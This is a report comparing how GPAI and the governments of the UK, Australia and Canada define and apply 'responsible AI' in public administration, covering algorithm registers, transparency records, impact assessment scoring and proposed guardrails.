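# "Responsible AI" in civilian government: the Global Partnership on AI, the UK, Australia, Canada and Singapore

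## What governments mean by "responsible AI", and how the Global Partnership on AI used it

"Responsible AI" is a label for developing and using artificial intelligence under human accountability, law and ethical principles. Governments have used it in the names of working groups, units, consultations and staff rules, and each defines it somewhat differently. Armed forces also use the phrase for their own rules on weapons and command. This report compares its civilian use by the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, and by the governments of the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Singapore.

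Two other terms are close in meaning to "responsible AI". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy forum of mostly wealthy democracies, prefers "trustworthy AI" for AI that meets its own principles. "AI safety" means preventing serious harm from AI systems. In the declarations of the international AI summits since 2023, it mainly means preventing harm from misuse or loss of control of the most capable models.

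The terms differ in emphasis. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to pick claims for fraud checks. Someone thinking about responsible AI will ask which official approved the model and who answers to a claimant whose benefits are wrongly cut off. Trustworthiness has more to do with the model itself, such as whether it is accurate, whether it treats groups fairly and whether anyone can explain its output. A safety researcher, in the summits' sense, would probably not examine the model at all, because it would not help anyone build a weapon or operate outside its operators' control.

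Still, the terms overlap a great deal, as the OECD AI Principles show. They are part of a Recommendation that governments adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024, and that the OECD (2024) calls the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The five principles are inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Safety is therefore one part of trustworthy AI and accountability, the core of responsible AI, is another, so a government could change the label it uses without changing any duties.

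### A partnership of governments and experts

France and Canada announced GPAI in 2019, and it began work in June 2020 with a secretariat at the OECD. According to the OECD's *Responsible AI Working Group* page, its founding mission was to support AI "based on human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation, and economic growth" while serving the United Nations' development goals. By the end of 2023 it had 29 members. The Indian think tank Gateway House noted that they included the United States, France, Japan and India, but not China.

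Governments sat on a ministerial council and an executive council. Experts worked separately, in four groups: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Canada and France paid for support centres in Montreal and Paris, which helped run the projects. The Responsible AI group worked with the Montreal centre, known as CEIMIA.

Governments nominated some of the group's experts, and others put themselves forward. All of them acted independently, and GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022) carries a notice that its contents are the experts' opinions and not necessarily the members' views. No government signed anything the group wrote, and none of it was binding.

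In 2022 the group had 64 experts from 25 countries, plus 11 observers. About 65 per cent of the members came from science and 25 per cent from civil society. Only about 10 per cent came from industry, though the group's subject was largely what companies and agencies build. The group wanted a better balance and more members from the Global South.

### The group's definition, and what it would rule out

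The group explained what it meant by "responsible AI" in its 2023 report, which the OECD later reposted as GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2025). The group wrote that it is "those that shape the AI tools who should take responsibility", and that the term does not mean giving machines a responsibility that would relieve people, governments and organisations of theirs. Those who shape the tools should act under the rule of law and consider an ethical framework that includes human rights, so that society can trust the systems. The group also wanted training and awareness "to enable the participation of all".

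This definition is a clear and useful reply to the excuse that "the computer decided", but it is much harder to say which systems it would exclude. In 2020, students in Britain protested against an algorithm that had calculated A-level grades for school leavers. A public exam regulator designed it and had to answer for it afterwards. Its designers could say that they had considered fairness, and the definition requires consideration without setting a limit on error or unequal treatment. The rule-of-law clause would exclude unlawful systems, but a court can stop those whether or not they are called responsible. Read strictly, "the participation of all" would exclude nearly every government system. However, the group was describing its own mandate, not setting a test for which systems qualify.

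One of the group's papers did set a requirement that a system could fail. The proposal, published in July 2023 and listed on the OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI* page, said that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models should have to supply a way to detect the models' output as a condition of public release.

Most of the group's projects were of a different kind. Three of the four it reported on in 2022 were about using AI for good purposes: tackling climate change and biodiversity loss, discovering drugs, and responding to pandemics. The fourth looked for ways governments could study how social media recommendation systems affect users. Later projects covered gender equality and the difficulties of scaling up AI products responsibly. The group therefore often used "responsible" to mean "beneficial", which is a looser idea than accountability.

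### A sandbox for procurement

Two projects came closer to the daily work of officials. One was a sandbox, a controlled setting in which governments could assess AI products they had bought. CEIMIA's *Sandbox for responsible AI public procurement* describes how experts would hold workshops with governments to choose use cases, build a prototype, and revise it after each round of tests. Governments would get a technical specification, a testing protocol and a template that others could copy, and would learn where their own purchasing rules had gaps.

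The sandbox was a sensible idea, because an agency can still refuse a system when it is buying one. But it appears never to have got beyond a design. CEIMIA was still inviting governments to come forward as pilots, the group's 2024 work plan leaves the sandbox out, and the OECD's archive of the group's reports has nothing from it.

### The study of public registers

The other project produced much more. Since about 2020, some public bodies have published registers of the algorithms they use, and GPAI's experts wanted to know whether these registers make government more transparent. In *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, Arriagada and Garrido (2024) picked three registers from a list of 83 worldwide. The three differed in location, who ran them and how they gathered information. Arriagada and Garrido interviewed one person who ran each register and six people who supplied entries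 to the registers or used them, for about an hour each. They also spent a month working through each website as a visitor would.

| | Chile: Algoritmos Públicos | EU: Public Sector Tech Watch | UK: Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | A university | European Commission | Central government |
| Entries, late 2024 | 101 | 1,666 | 9 |
| Fields per entry | 17 to 19 | 46 | 37 to 72 |
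| Main source of entries | Press releases, websites, tender lists | Press releases, submissions, interviews | Forms that agencies fill in |

There is a trade-off between how many tools a register covers and how much detail it gives on each. The EU register is the largest by far, though about a fifth of its entries are blockchain, virtual reality and other technologies that are not AI. The UK team collected long accounts of very few tools, and an agency had to clear each account, much as it would a press release. In Chile, formal information requests found 90 automated systems in public use, only 11 of which had any public information about them. That is probably the most useful figure in the study, because it gives some idea of how much a register built from published material will miss.

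No register published source code, and none had a field for whether, and at what stage, a human controls the system. The lack of a field on human control matters for a study presented as responsible AI work, because human accountability is supposed to be central to responsible AI. Entries could also be wrong. One researcher checked a tool listed in the EU register and found that the Italian anti-corruption authority named there had never put it into use.

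The registers' readers are mostly officials looking for ideas and academics looking for cases, with some journalists. None of the three teams had a measure of its register's effect, and the UK team had no access to visitor statistics. A member of that team defended the low readership by saying that people like to know the information is available for experts to check, even if they never read it themselves. That may be right, and it is based on the team's earlier research into public attitudes, but it works only if experts do check the information. The study interviewed nobody as a citizen affected by a decision, so it cannot establish how useful a register is to someone refused a benefit.

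Arriagada and Garrido also compared the three registers with the Responsible AI group's mandate and judged that all three fitted it because they put citizens at the centre. But in the same study they found that none of the teams had put the general public at the centre of its communication, and a member of the EU team told them that the register's purpose was not to make algorithms transparent.

Their volume of recommendations, also called *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), finds that very few registers anywhere offer "meaningful transparency", meaning enough information for the public to evaluate a system. Agencies under-report because no law requires them to report and they face no consequences if they don't, but also because of secrecy, security and fear of a backlash. The worldwide count supports the link between legal obligation and reporting. Of 75 active registers,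 37 were in the United States, where a 2020 executive order required federal agencies to list their uses of AI.

Arriagada and Garrido advise governments starting a register to agree on a minimum set of fields, use open formats so that registers can be compared, and decide who the readers are and write for them. They advise governments that already have a register to update it on a schedule, measure its use, and perhaps reward agencies with a "transparency seal". A decision tree helps officials choose the instrument. If an algorithm affects people's rights in areas such as health or justice, the government should publish information about it without being asked; for internal tools, answering requests may be enough. Oddly, little of this advice follows from the diagnosis. If missing obligations explain the missing entries, the obvious remedy is a duty to register, but Arriagada and Garrido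 only ask governments to work out whether administrative rules are necessary.

### Safety work under the same roof

GPAI's work included safety. In December 2023, after the G7 governments had asked for such cooperation, it added a project on the Safety and Assurance of Generative AI, or SAFE, to its plan for the following year. *SAFE Project*, a page by NICT, the Japanese research institute that hosts GPAI's Tokyo support centre, its third, describes the work. About 400 experts received a call for participation, and 18 got places. They worked on the technical safety of large language models, the data behind them, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of task. For AGI, they built a searchable database that pairs risks with possible remedies.

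GPAI (2025) tied SAFE to the commitments from the Bletchley and Seoul summits and presented it as an initiative across the working groups, so it did not belong to the Responsible AI group alone. But some of the same people were involved in both. Cyrus Hodes, a co-lead of SAFE, had been an observer in the group. Alistair Knott, who co-led the group's social media project, was among the experts who wrote the SAFE report with Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2025), *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models*. In 2022 the group's list also included Yoshua Bengio, who was co-leading the project on drug discovery, and Stuart Russell. They are two of the best-known scientists to warn about losing control of AI. People who worried about safety evidently could work under the "responsible AI" label, whether or not they were working on safety at the time.

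### The merger with the OECD

The agreement under which the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023, and talks on a new one failed. According to a concept note by GPAI (2024), members obtained a six-month extension, and a working group of 18 of them proposed either moving the secretariat out of the OECD or joining forces with the OECD and keeping the GPAI name. In March 2024 members chose to join forces with the OECD, partly to reduce costs and duplication.

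Ministers announced the integrated partnership in New Delhi in July 2024. It began with 44 members, all with equal standing whether or not they belong to the OECD. GPAI's experts and the OECD's own network merged into a single expert community. Business, trade unions, civil society and the support centres may speak in the plenary, the main working body, but only governments make decisions.

The plenary must now also approve anything that carries the GPAI brand. This gives experts less freedom, but what they publish now has the backing of governments, which the old group's reports never had. The register and SAFE reports came between the two arrangements. Experts had planned them before the merger, and neither GPAI's members nor the OECD's approved them.

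GPAI's wording also changed. The declaration that GPAI (2024) issued from New Delhi aims for "human-centric, safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" and does not use the word "responsible". The word is also absent from the summary by GPAI (2026) of a ministers' meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, chaired by Singapore and Korea. GPAI's mission in that summary is to champion AI that is human-centric, good for growth and well-being, and "safe, secure and trustworthy", on the basis of the OECD AI Principles. Its current work is mostly about information: tracking national policies, gathering live data on computing capacity and investment, analysing AI agents, and improving the system through which companies report on a voluntary G7 code of conduct. GPAI also plans to develop a policy toolkit with countries and organisations outside its membership to help economies worldwide benefit from AI.

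### How much influence it has had

Independent assessments of GPAI are scarce, and its finances are difficult to assess because Canada, France and Japan each fund their own support centre and the country in the chair normally pays for the annual ministerial meeting. In February 2026 the ministers spoke of GPAI's "growing relevance and influence", and pointed to the countries wanting to join and to two new members, Malta and Saudi Arabia. Interest in membership is limited evidence of influence on government practice, because admission depends chiefly on a commitment to the OECD Recommendation, which is much easier than changing how a ministry buys or runs its software.

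The OECD makes a stronger claim for the social media project, saying that it influenced the development of the EU's AI Act and the G7's work on advanced AI. If true, this would be by far the group's largest effect, but the OECD does not say which provision changed or how.

Smaller effects are easier to trace. *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool* (2026), by the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, cites the register project. CEIMIA's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* describes a second phase in which the experts set out to refine the template that British agencies fill in for a public register. The Government Digital Service now manages that register through its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*.

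## The United Kingdom and Australia: a renamed unit and a national consultation

The Government Digital Service took over that register in January 2025, when ministers broke up the unit that had worked on it. The government had founded the unit in 2018 as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). *This is not a drill*, a note on the unit's work by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes the CDEI's purpose as finding ways to "maximise the benefits" of data and AI for society and the economy.

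On 6 February 2024 it became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA). The unit said the change was "to more accurately reflect its mission" and that the new name highlighted its work on "tools and techniques that enable responsible adoption of AI" (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, 2024). This work was to support the wider aim of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), to drive innovation and economic growth.

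The new name replaced "ethics" with "adoption". In principle that is a real change, because a centre for ethics can advise an agency not to use a technology, while a unit for adoption succeeds when agencies use it. In practice the difference was probably smaller, because the CDEI had aimed to maximise benefits from the start, and the renamed unit still encouraged teams to ask early on whether data-driven technology could help with their problem.

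Ministers dropped "ethics" from the unit's name on the day they answered the consultation on their 2023 white paper on AI regulation. The white paper had set out five principles for existing regulators to apply, in place of a new AI law. That same month, one of the unit's ideas became compulsory. Departments have had to comply since February 2024 with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), the template behind the register, according to a minister's answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).

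### How the unit's main tool worked

In March 2024 the unit gathered its guidance into one collection, the UK Government's *Responsible AI Toolkit*. It has four parts: advice for organisations deploying data-driven tools, an introduction to AI assurance (ways of checking that a system does what its makers claim), the ATRS, and research into public attitudes. Most of the toolkit is reading material. The unit's most practical tool was a workshop, which the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *The Model for Responsible Innovation* (2024) describes in detail.

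The Model's goal is trustworthiness, and eight "Fundamentals" lead to it: transparency, accountability, human-centred value, fairness, privacy, safety, security and societal wellbeing. Six "Conditions" support these, including suitable data, clear limits on a system's use and effective governance. For instance, a fair system requires representative training data.

A workshop ran as follows:

1. A week beforehand, the project team filled in a sheet with the background to its system.
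2. The unit's experts took the team through the Fundamentals with prompt questions. For transparency, they might ask whether people would know they were dealing with an AI, and how the team would tell them the way an outcome was reached.
3. If it seemed useful, a further session covered the Conditions.
4. The experts wrote a short report on the main risks, possible remedies and next steps.
5. Six months later they met the team again to find out what it had done.

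The unit called this "red-teaming", which in AI safety usually means attacking a model to find out how it fails. Here, outsiders instead questioned the people building a system, and could only work with what those people knew and were willing to tell them. That can still be enough to catch a problem early. The energy department was developing a chatbot to advise staff who run projects, and the risks discussed in its session included sensitive data appearing in the answers and training data making them biased. A programme that links justice, health and local government data changed how it handled ethical risks after its workshops. Both accounts come from the unit itself, and neither covers how the finished systems performed.

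The Model has no pass mark. The unit wrote that a team need not maximise every Fundamental, because more of one can mean less of another, and it had no power to stop a project that did badly. It also had a modest idea of safety, which was that a system should behave reliably as intended and should not inflict undue physical or mental harm. This would cover a health chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but it has little to do with safety in the summits' sense.

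### The break-up and the advisory panel

The unit published the Model in November 2024 and closed about ten weeks later. In January 2025 the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced where its staff would go. Those who worked with the public sector, including on transparency records, joined an enlarged Government Digital Service. Work on AI assurance and on the Manchester Prize, a government AI competition, moved to a new AI Opportunities Unit. The researchers on public attitudes joined a digital inclusion team. The stated aim of putting specialists close to the people driving adoption is sensible, but the change left no single government body dedicated to responsible technology.

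The same post promised a Responsible AI Advisory Panel, which first met more than thirteen months later. Applications opened in July 2025, and the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* dates the first meeting to 2 March 2026. Jeni Tennison, who runs the campaign group Connected by Data, chairs the panel. The 14 other members come from organisations including the Trades Union Congress, Lloyds Banking Group, Mumsnet and the University of Cambridge.

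In the Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026), Tennison wrote that "responsible AI" is hard to define, but that the public sector clearly shouldn't be irresponsible. Her list of what it includes ranges from effectiveness, equity and security to environmental sustainability, democratic legitimacy and value for money. It doesn't include accountability or safety by name, though democratic legitimacy comes close to accountability. With value for money included, the term covers nearly everything anyone could want from a well-run project.

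She also said that the panel is a pilot and "not a governance body", and that it can advise but cannot give assurance that public bodies are acting responsibly. It has begun to work with teams building AI tutoring tools and a reusable government service called Gov Voice, and has already identified a problem for any department with a chatbot. A language model's answers are hard to test when an agency has no collection of questions answered well in the past, and a disclaimer is a poor substitute for testing when the government is the one giving the wrong answer.

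### What binds a department in 2026

Officials work under a mixture of law, policy and advice, and only some of it has "responsible" in the text.

| Instrument | What it asks of a department | Force |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Safeguards for people subject to significant, solely automated decisions | Law, since 5 February 2026 |
| Equality Act 2010 | Avoid discrimination and consider effects on protected groups | Law |
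| ATRS | Publish a record of each tool in scope | Government policy |
| *AI Playbook*, February 2025 | Follow ten principles for AI use | Guidance |
| *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated December 2025 | Work through seven principles and a self-assessment | Guidance |

The UK Government's *AI Playbook* (2025) is a guide to the "safe, responsible and effective" use of AI. It advises officials to know the technology's limits, use it lawfully and securely, and keep meaningful human control. The government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* brings back the word "ethics", which the unit dropped from its name. Safety is one of the framework's seven principles, and it covers harm to institutions and the environment. The government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* adds a role for AI governance officers, who oversee an organisation's AI policies. This advice is reasonable, but much of it is not legally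 binding.

Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that Article 22C, the newest legal protection, gives people the right to receive information about a solely automated decision, make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced them. Under the *Playbook*, departments should have humans validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced, so a department that follows this advice properly takes its decision outside Article 22C. The claimant gets a human check but loses those specific rights, which is a good exchange only if the official really does check. General public law still applies, including an official's duty to make reasonable inquiries before deciding.

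### How many records departments have published

The ATRS covers tools that significantly influence decisions that affect the public, or that deal directly with the public. It applies to departments and to arm's-length bodies (public bodies run at some distance from ministers) that serve the public. Publication was slow at first. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counts 59 records as of May 2025, 53 of them published in the previous twelve months. The recorded systems include one that picks garages for inspection visits, one that issues energy bill rebates automatically, and the Met Office's weather supercomputer.

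In July 2025 a minister put the total at over 70, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). In November another minister told Parliament it was over 36, presumably using an old or partial count. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site. These totals also include councils and other bodies that publish voluntarily, so the number from departments alone is lower.

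It is hard to judge whether 125 is a lot. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the tools they had identified as in scope. It calls the result a full picture of central government, but the target covered only tools identified by March 2025 and left out arm's-length bodies. In February 2026 the minister Ian Murray told Parliament, in an answer carried in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), that no single mechanism counts the AI tools in use across departments. Without that count, nobody outside government can work out what share of those tools the register covers.

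Murray also explained that the government enforces the duty through spending controls, because the ATRS is a policy and not a law. A team that wants money for a tool in scope must first commit to publishing a record. Most registers have weaker enforcement, judging by the under-reporting that GPAI's study found. But the instructions to officials are less strict than the minister's answer. The UK Government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) requires an explanation only for spending requests above a certain level of risk or scrutiny, and adds that answering "no" will not lead to automatic rejection.

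Critics want legislation. In September 2026, Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* described the public sector's adoption of AI as opaque and unaccountable, and asked the government to regulate it on human rights grounds. Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs wrote forewords to the group's report. The growth of the register partly answers the charge of opacity, but the campaigners have the better case on accountability because a published record doesn't give anyone the right to challenge a decision.

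### The safety institute changes its name too

In February 2025, a few weeks after the RTA's break-up, the government also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. DSIT had set up the institute in 2023 to test advanced models. The minister Feryal Clark had already signalled a change of tone in PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025), where she contrasted her government's interest in AI's opportunities with its predecessor's attention to disaster.

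Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, days after Britain declined to sign the Paris summit text. His reason was that the institute should concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change.

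The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, objected to the exclusion of bias. An algorithm that treats one group worse than another can do serious harm without threatening national security, and the AI Security Institute had technical skills that departments lack. The government could reply that equality law and its own ethics guidance already deal with bias, and that a small team of specialists should work on dangers nobody else can test for. That division of labour is fair if somebody else tests for bias, but ministers had just broken up the RTA, an obvious candidate for the job.

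The institute continued to study loss of control after it was renamed, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Clark's "doomsday scenarios" therefore remained part of its work. The renaming mainly removed the part of its remit closest to "responsible AI".

### Australia asks about "safe and responsible" AI

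In June 2023 Australia's industry department published a discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, with 20 questions. The department asked which risks existing law missed, whether the state should ban any uses outright, whether public bodies and companies needed different rules, and whether obligations should rise with risk. The paper defined technical terms such as machine learning and generative AI, but used "safe and responsible" as a single phrase without distinguishing the two words.

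That helped keep the consultation broad. The Australian Government received over 500 submissions, more than 20 per cent of them from individuals, and heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and over 200 at roundtables. The government took the individual submissions as a sign that citizens care about the subject, though a hundred or so self-selected people are weak evidence of that. The submissions raised concerns about both legitimate but high-risk uses and unforeseen dangers from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones.

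In its interim response of January 2024, the Australian government concluded that current regulatory frameworks "do not fully address the risks of AI". It promised clearer and stronger laws, as well as testing, transparency and accountability measures for high-risk settings, where it wanted AI to be "safe and reliable". Low-risk uses could continue "largely unimpeded". The stated goal no longer included the word "responsible", which remained in the consultation's title, but the government kept the accountability measures.

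### The guardrails that did not become law

The government followed this up in September 2024 with a proposal for ten mandatory guardrails, which would have been legal obligations on those who develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. Organisations would have had to manage risks, test their systems before and after release, keep humans able to intervene, tell people when AI was involved, let them challenge outcomes, keep records, and show that they had complied. The proposal would also have covered the most advanced general-purpose models, whatever their use. Ministers offered three legal routes: amending existing laws one by one, passing a framework law to guide those amendments, or passing a single AI Act. On the same day, the government published a voluntary standard with nearly the same ten items, which took effect at once.

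In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until reviews had identified the gaps in existing law. The National AI Plan, published that December, left the guardrails out and relied on existing laws and regulators, with changes where specific problems appeared.

There is a good case for this. Australian consumer, privacy and discrimination law mostly applies whatever technology a company uses, so a bank that discriminates breaks the same law whether or not it uses an algorithm. Regulators know their industries, and a separate AI law could duplicate their rules. It would also need a definition of AI, which is hard to get right and quickly goes out of date. The Commission also estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade, and worried that premature rules would put some of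 that gain at risk.

However, existing law mostly applies after harm has occurred. Somebody has to discover that an algorithm was involved, prove that it caused the damage and pay for the case. A deployer's regulator may also have little power over the foreign company that trained the model. The guardrails would have placed obligations on developers before release, which guidance to a bank or a hospital cannot do.

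Both sides can cite Australia's own worst experience, the Robodebt scheme. Starting in 2015, the government averaged welfare recipients' annual incomes and raised false debts against large numbers of them. The scheme was already unlawful, so in one sense the law had no gap, but it ran for years before the government gave it up, which is a strong argument for checks in advance. However, the method was simple arithmetic, and a law limited to AI might not have applied to it. A duty to test any automated decision system before using it on the public, whether or not it counts as AI, would have helped most. The government could write such a duty into existing law, but the promise to fix specific problems as they appear doesn't by itself create one.

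In November 2025, shortly before the Plan, the Australian government also announced an AI Safety Institute, a name Britain had dropped for its own institute nine months earlier. The Australian institute was given about A$30 million and was planned to start in early 2026. Its job is to test advanced systems, share information and advise regulators, and it has no power to impose obligations.

### Rules for Australia's own agencies

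The government was more willing to bind itself. The Digital Transformation Agency runs its Policy for the responsible use of AI in government, which took effect in September 2024. Version 2.0 replaced the original on 15 December 2025. Every agency under the policy must have an official accountable for carrying it out and a public statement on how the agency uses AI. The new version adds a strategic position on AI, an internal register of uses, an accountable person for each use in scope, staff training, and an impact assessment before higher-risk uses go ahead. Agencies must report high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency. The duties were phased in, with the strategic position due by June 2026 and several others by this December.

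The duty to publish a statement is the easiest to check. In 2026, ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* counted 112 published statements among 126 agencies, with 11 agencies exempt and only three still to publish, so compliance is nearly complete by that measure. But it also compared the statements' wording and found nothing original in the health department's.

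In February 2026, the Canberra news outlet Region (2026) reported that researchers who examined the quality of the statements had found many agencies were not properly meeting the transparency requirements. The researchers first searched for the statements as a member of the public would, then worked from official lists. Region also reported that the government had scrapped a promised AI advisory body for the public service, so Australia lacks even the limited outside advice that Britain's panel offers.

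A statement can meet the standard for statements and still leave out much of the policy. APS AI Tracker's *External Reporting Australia*, which uses a language model to read the texts, found all eight required elements in that agency's statement of November 2026, but no mention of a strategic position or staff training. The agency may well have both. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* records a more candid approach. Early in 2026 the department published a table of its duties, with most marked "in development". It promised that a human would check every AI output, and removed an older promise to try to protect the public from negative impacts.

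Deadlines have slipped as well. The aged care regulator had promised to update its statement with an AI strategy by 15 June 2026, but APS AI Tracker's *Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission* dates the update to late September. Even the privacy and freedom of information regulator was slow, stating until October 2026 that it did not use AI. Its new statement, in APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*, discloses uses in case management and public advice, rules out AI for statutory decisions, and has a row of Xs in place of the date of its last update.

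Universities, journalists and volunteers do nearly all of this checking. The national audit office has examined one large user, the tax office, and in early 2025 judged its arrangements for adopting AI only partly effective. The audit looked at how the tax office governed its models, which no one could have learned from a public statement.

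## Canada and Singapore: rules and software tools for public officials

Before a Canadian federal department lets software make or support certain decisions about people, it must score the system's risks and publish the result. The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* (2026) page lists this duty alongside other items, most of which are advice. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that manages the public service, sets the rules, and its Secretariat maintains the tools and oversees compliance.

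The 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the Algorithmic Impact Assessment that departments complete under it are mandatory. The guiding principles and the guides on generative AI and AI agents are advice, though officials who follow them must still obey privacy, security and human rights law.

The Government of Canada's *Guiding principles for the use of AI in government* (2024) has 12 items. Under these principles, departments should be open about when and why they use AI, publish assessments and source code, let people contest automated decisions, and use zero-emissions systems "where appropriate". The word "safety" doesn't appear in the principles, and Canada gave the work on safety, in the sense used at the summits, to a separate AI safety institute, which it launched in November 2024.

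Canada's generative AI guide is meant for everyday work and sets out six principles, abbreviated "FASTER": fair, accountable, secure, transparent, educated and relevant. Under these principles, an official who drafts a letter with a chatbot should check the text for bias, take responsibility for it, keep protected information out of unapproved tools and be open about using AI. The official should also learn the tool's weaknesses and consider whether the task needs it.

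### Which systems the directive covers

The directive covers much less than the page it appears on, because it applies only to administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. For those decisions, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives it a broad scope that includes simple rule-based software as well as AI, and systems that only help an official decide. A tool that summarises a benefit claimant's file for an officer is in scope, even if the officer reads everything and makes the final decision. Britain's Article 22C stops applying once a human is meaningfully involved, so the Canadian rule is stronger on this point.

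The directive covers about 97 institutions, with large exceptions. Few bodies make more decisions about individuals than the Canada Revenue Agency, but it is exempt because of its founding law. The directive also excludes the armed forces, national security systems, and systems from before April 2020 that departments have not significantly changed. Research and testing are exempt until the results affect real clients, so the directive covers even a pilot if it affects them. Software that applies a fixed legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, is exempt because it does not replace human judgment.

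### How the assessment turns answers into duties

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to reduce that risk. Each answer earns points. The risk questions about data and impact together account for 107 of the 169 risk points.

| Group | Questions | Maximum points |
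|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Data quality, fairness and privacy measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to a raw score. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points (62 of 77), it deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines which of four impact levels applies.

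The levels determine which duties apply. The table lists the main duties from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since revised. The peer review row also matches the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
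| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human | A human |
| Approval to operate | No special approval | No special approval | Head of department | Treasury Board |

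Duties to explain decisions also become stricter at higher levels. At the bottom of the scale, a department can publish a general explanation of common results. At the top, it must explain the decision to each person it refuses a benefit or service. At every level, departments must also test for bias, consult lawyers and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

One published assessment covers a model that sorts Employment Insurance files. The model looks for cases in which recalculating a claim would change nothing, so that officers can spend their time on others. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this system, the department recorded a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. It used an older questionnaire, but the current rule shows how the arithmetic works:

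1. The mitigation score is 29 out of 77, or about 38 per cent. That is below 80 per cent, so there is no deduction.
2. The final score is therefore 30 out of 169, or about 18 per cent.
3. This is Level I, the level the department also reached. The system would need 44 points to reach Level II.

At Level I the department does not have to find a reviewer or notify claimants that a model set their files aside. One of its safeguards is that officers will recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about the file, but this is less reassuring when the claimant may not know that a model was involved.

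The deduction can also move a system to a lower level. Suppose another system has a raw score of 90, or 53 per cent, which puts it at Level III. If its team earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the system drops to Level II, where it no longer needs a human to make the final decision. Rewarding real safeguards is reasonable, but the team itself reports whether it has them. At Level II a peer reviewer should at least check the answers, but the deduction can also move a system from Level II to Level I, where there is no peer review.

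The Secretariat instructs teams to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it is a problem for risk questions, where a team that knows little about its data or its vendor's model can end up with a lower risk score than a team that has investigated both.

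Peer review is the main outside check. Reviewers need about five years' relevant experience, should first confirm the system's impact level, and may examine the model and its data. Departments must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before launch. However, the department chooses the reviewer, may pay for the review, and can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason.

### How many assessments are public

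In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of AI systems, which covers over 400 systems from 42 institutions. The government promised public consultations on the register's design in 2026 (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025).

In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries in the register. Government employees were the intended users of about 86 per cent of the systems. Departments were still developing 44 per cent of the systems and had put 39 per cent into production. The entries contained plenty of information about efficiency and technical capability, but little about training, errors or how officials use the output. One border agency tool uses 28 banks of personal data to produce ranked matches and security flags, but its entry includes almost nothing about how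 officers review them. Das and colleagues studied only the register's text, so they can show what it leaves out but not how well officers work.

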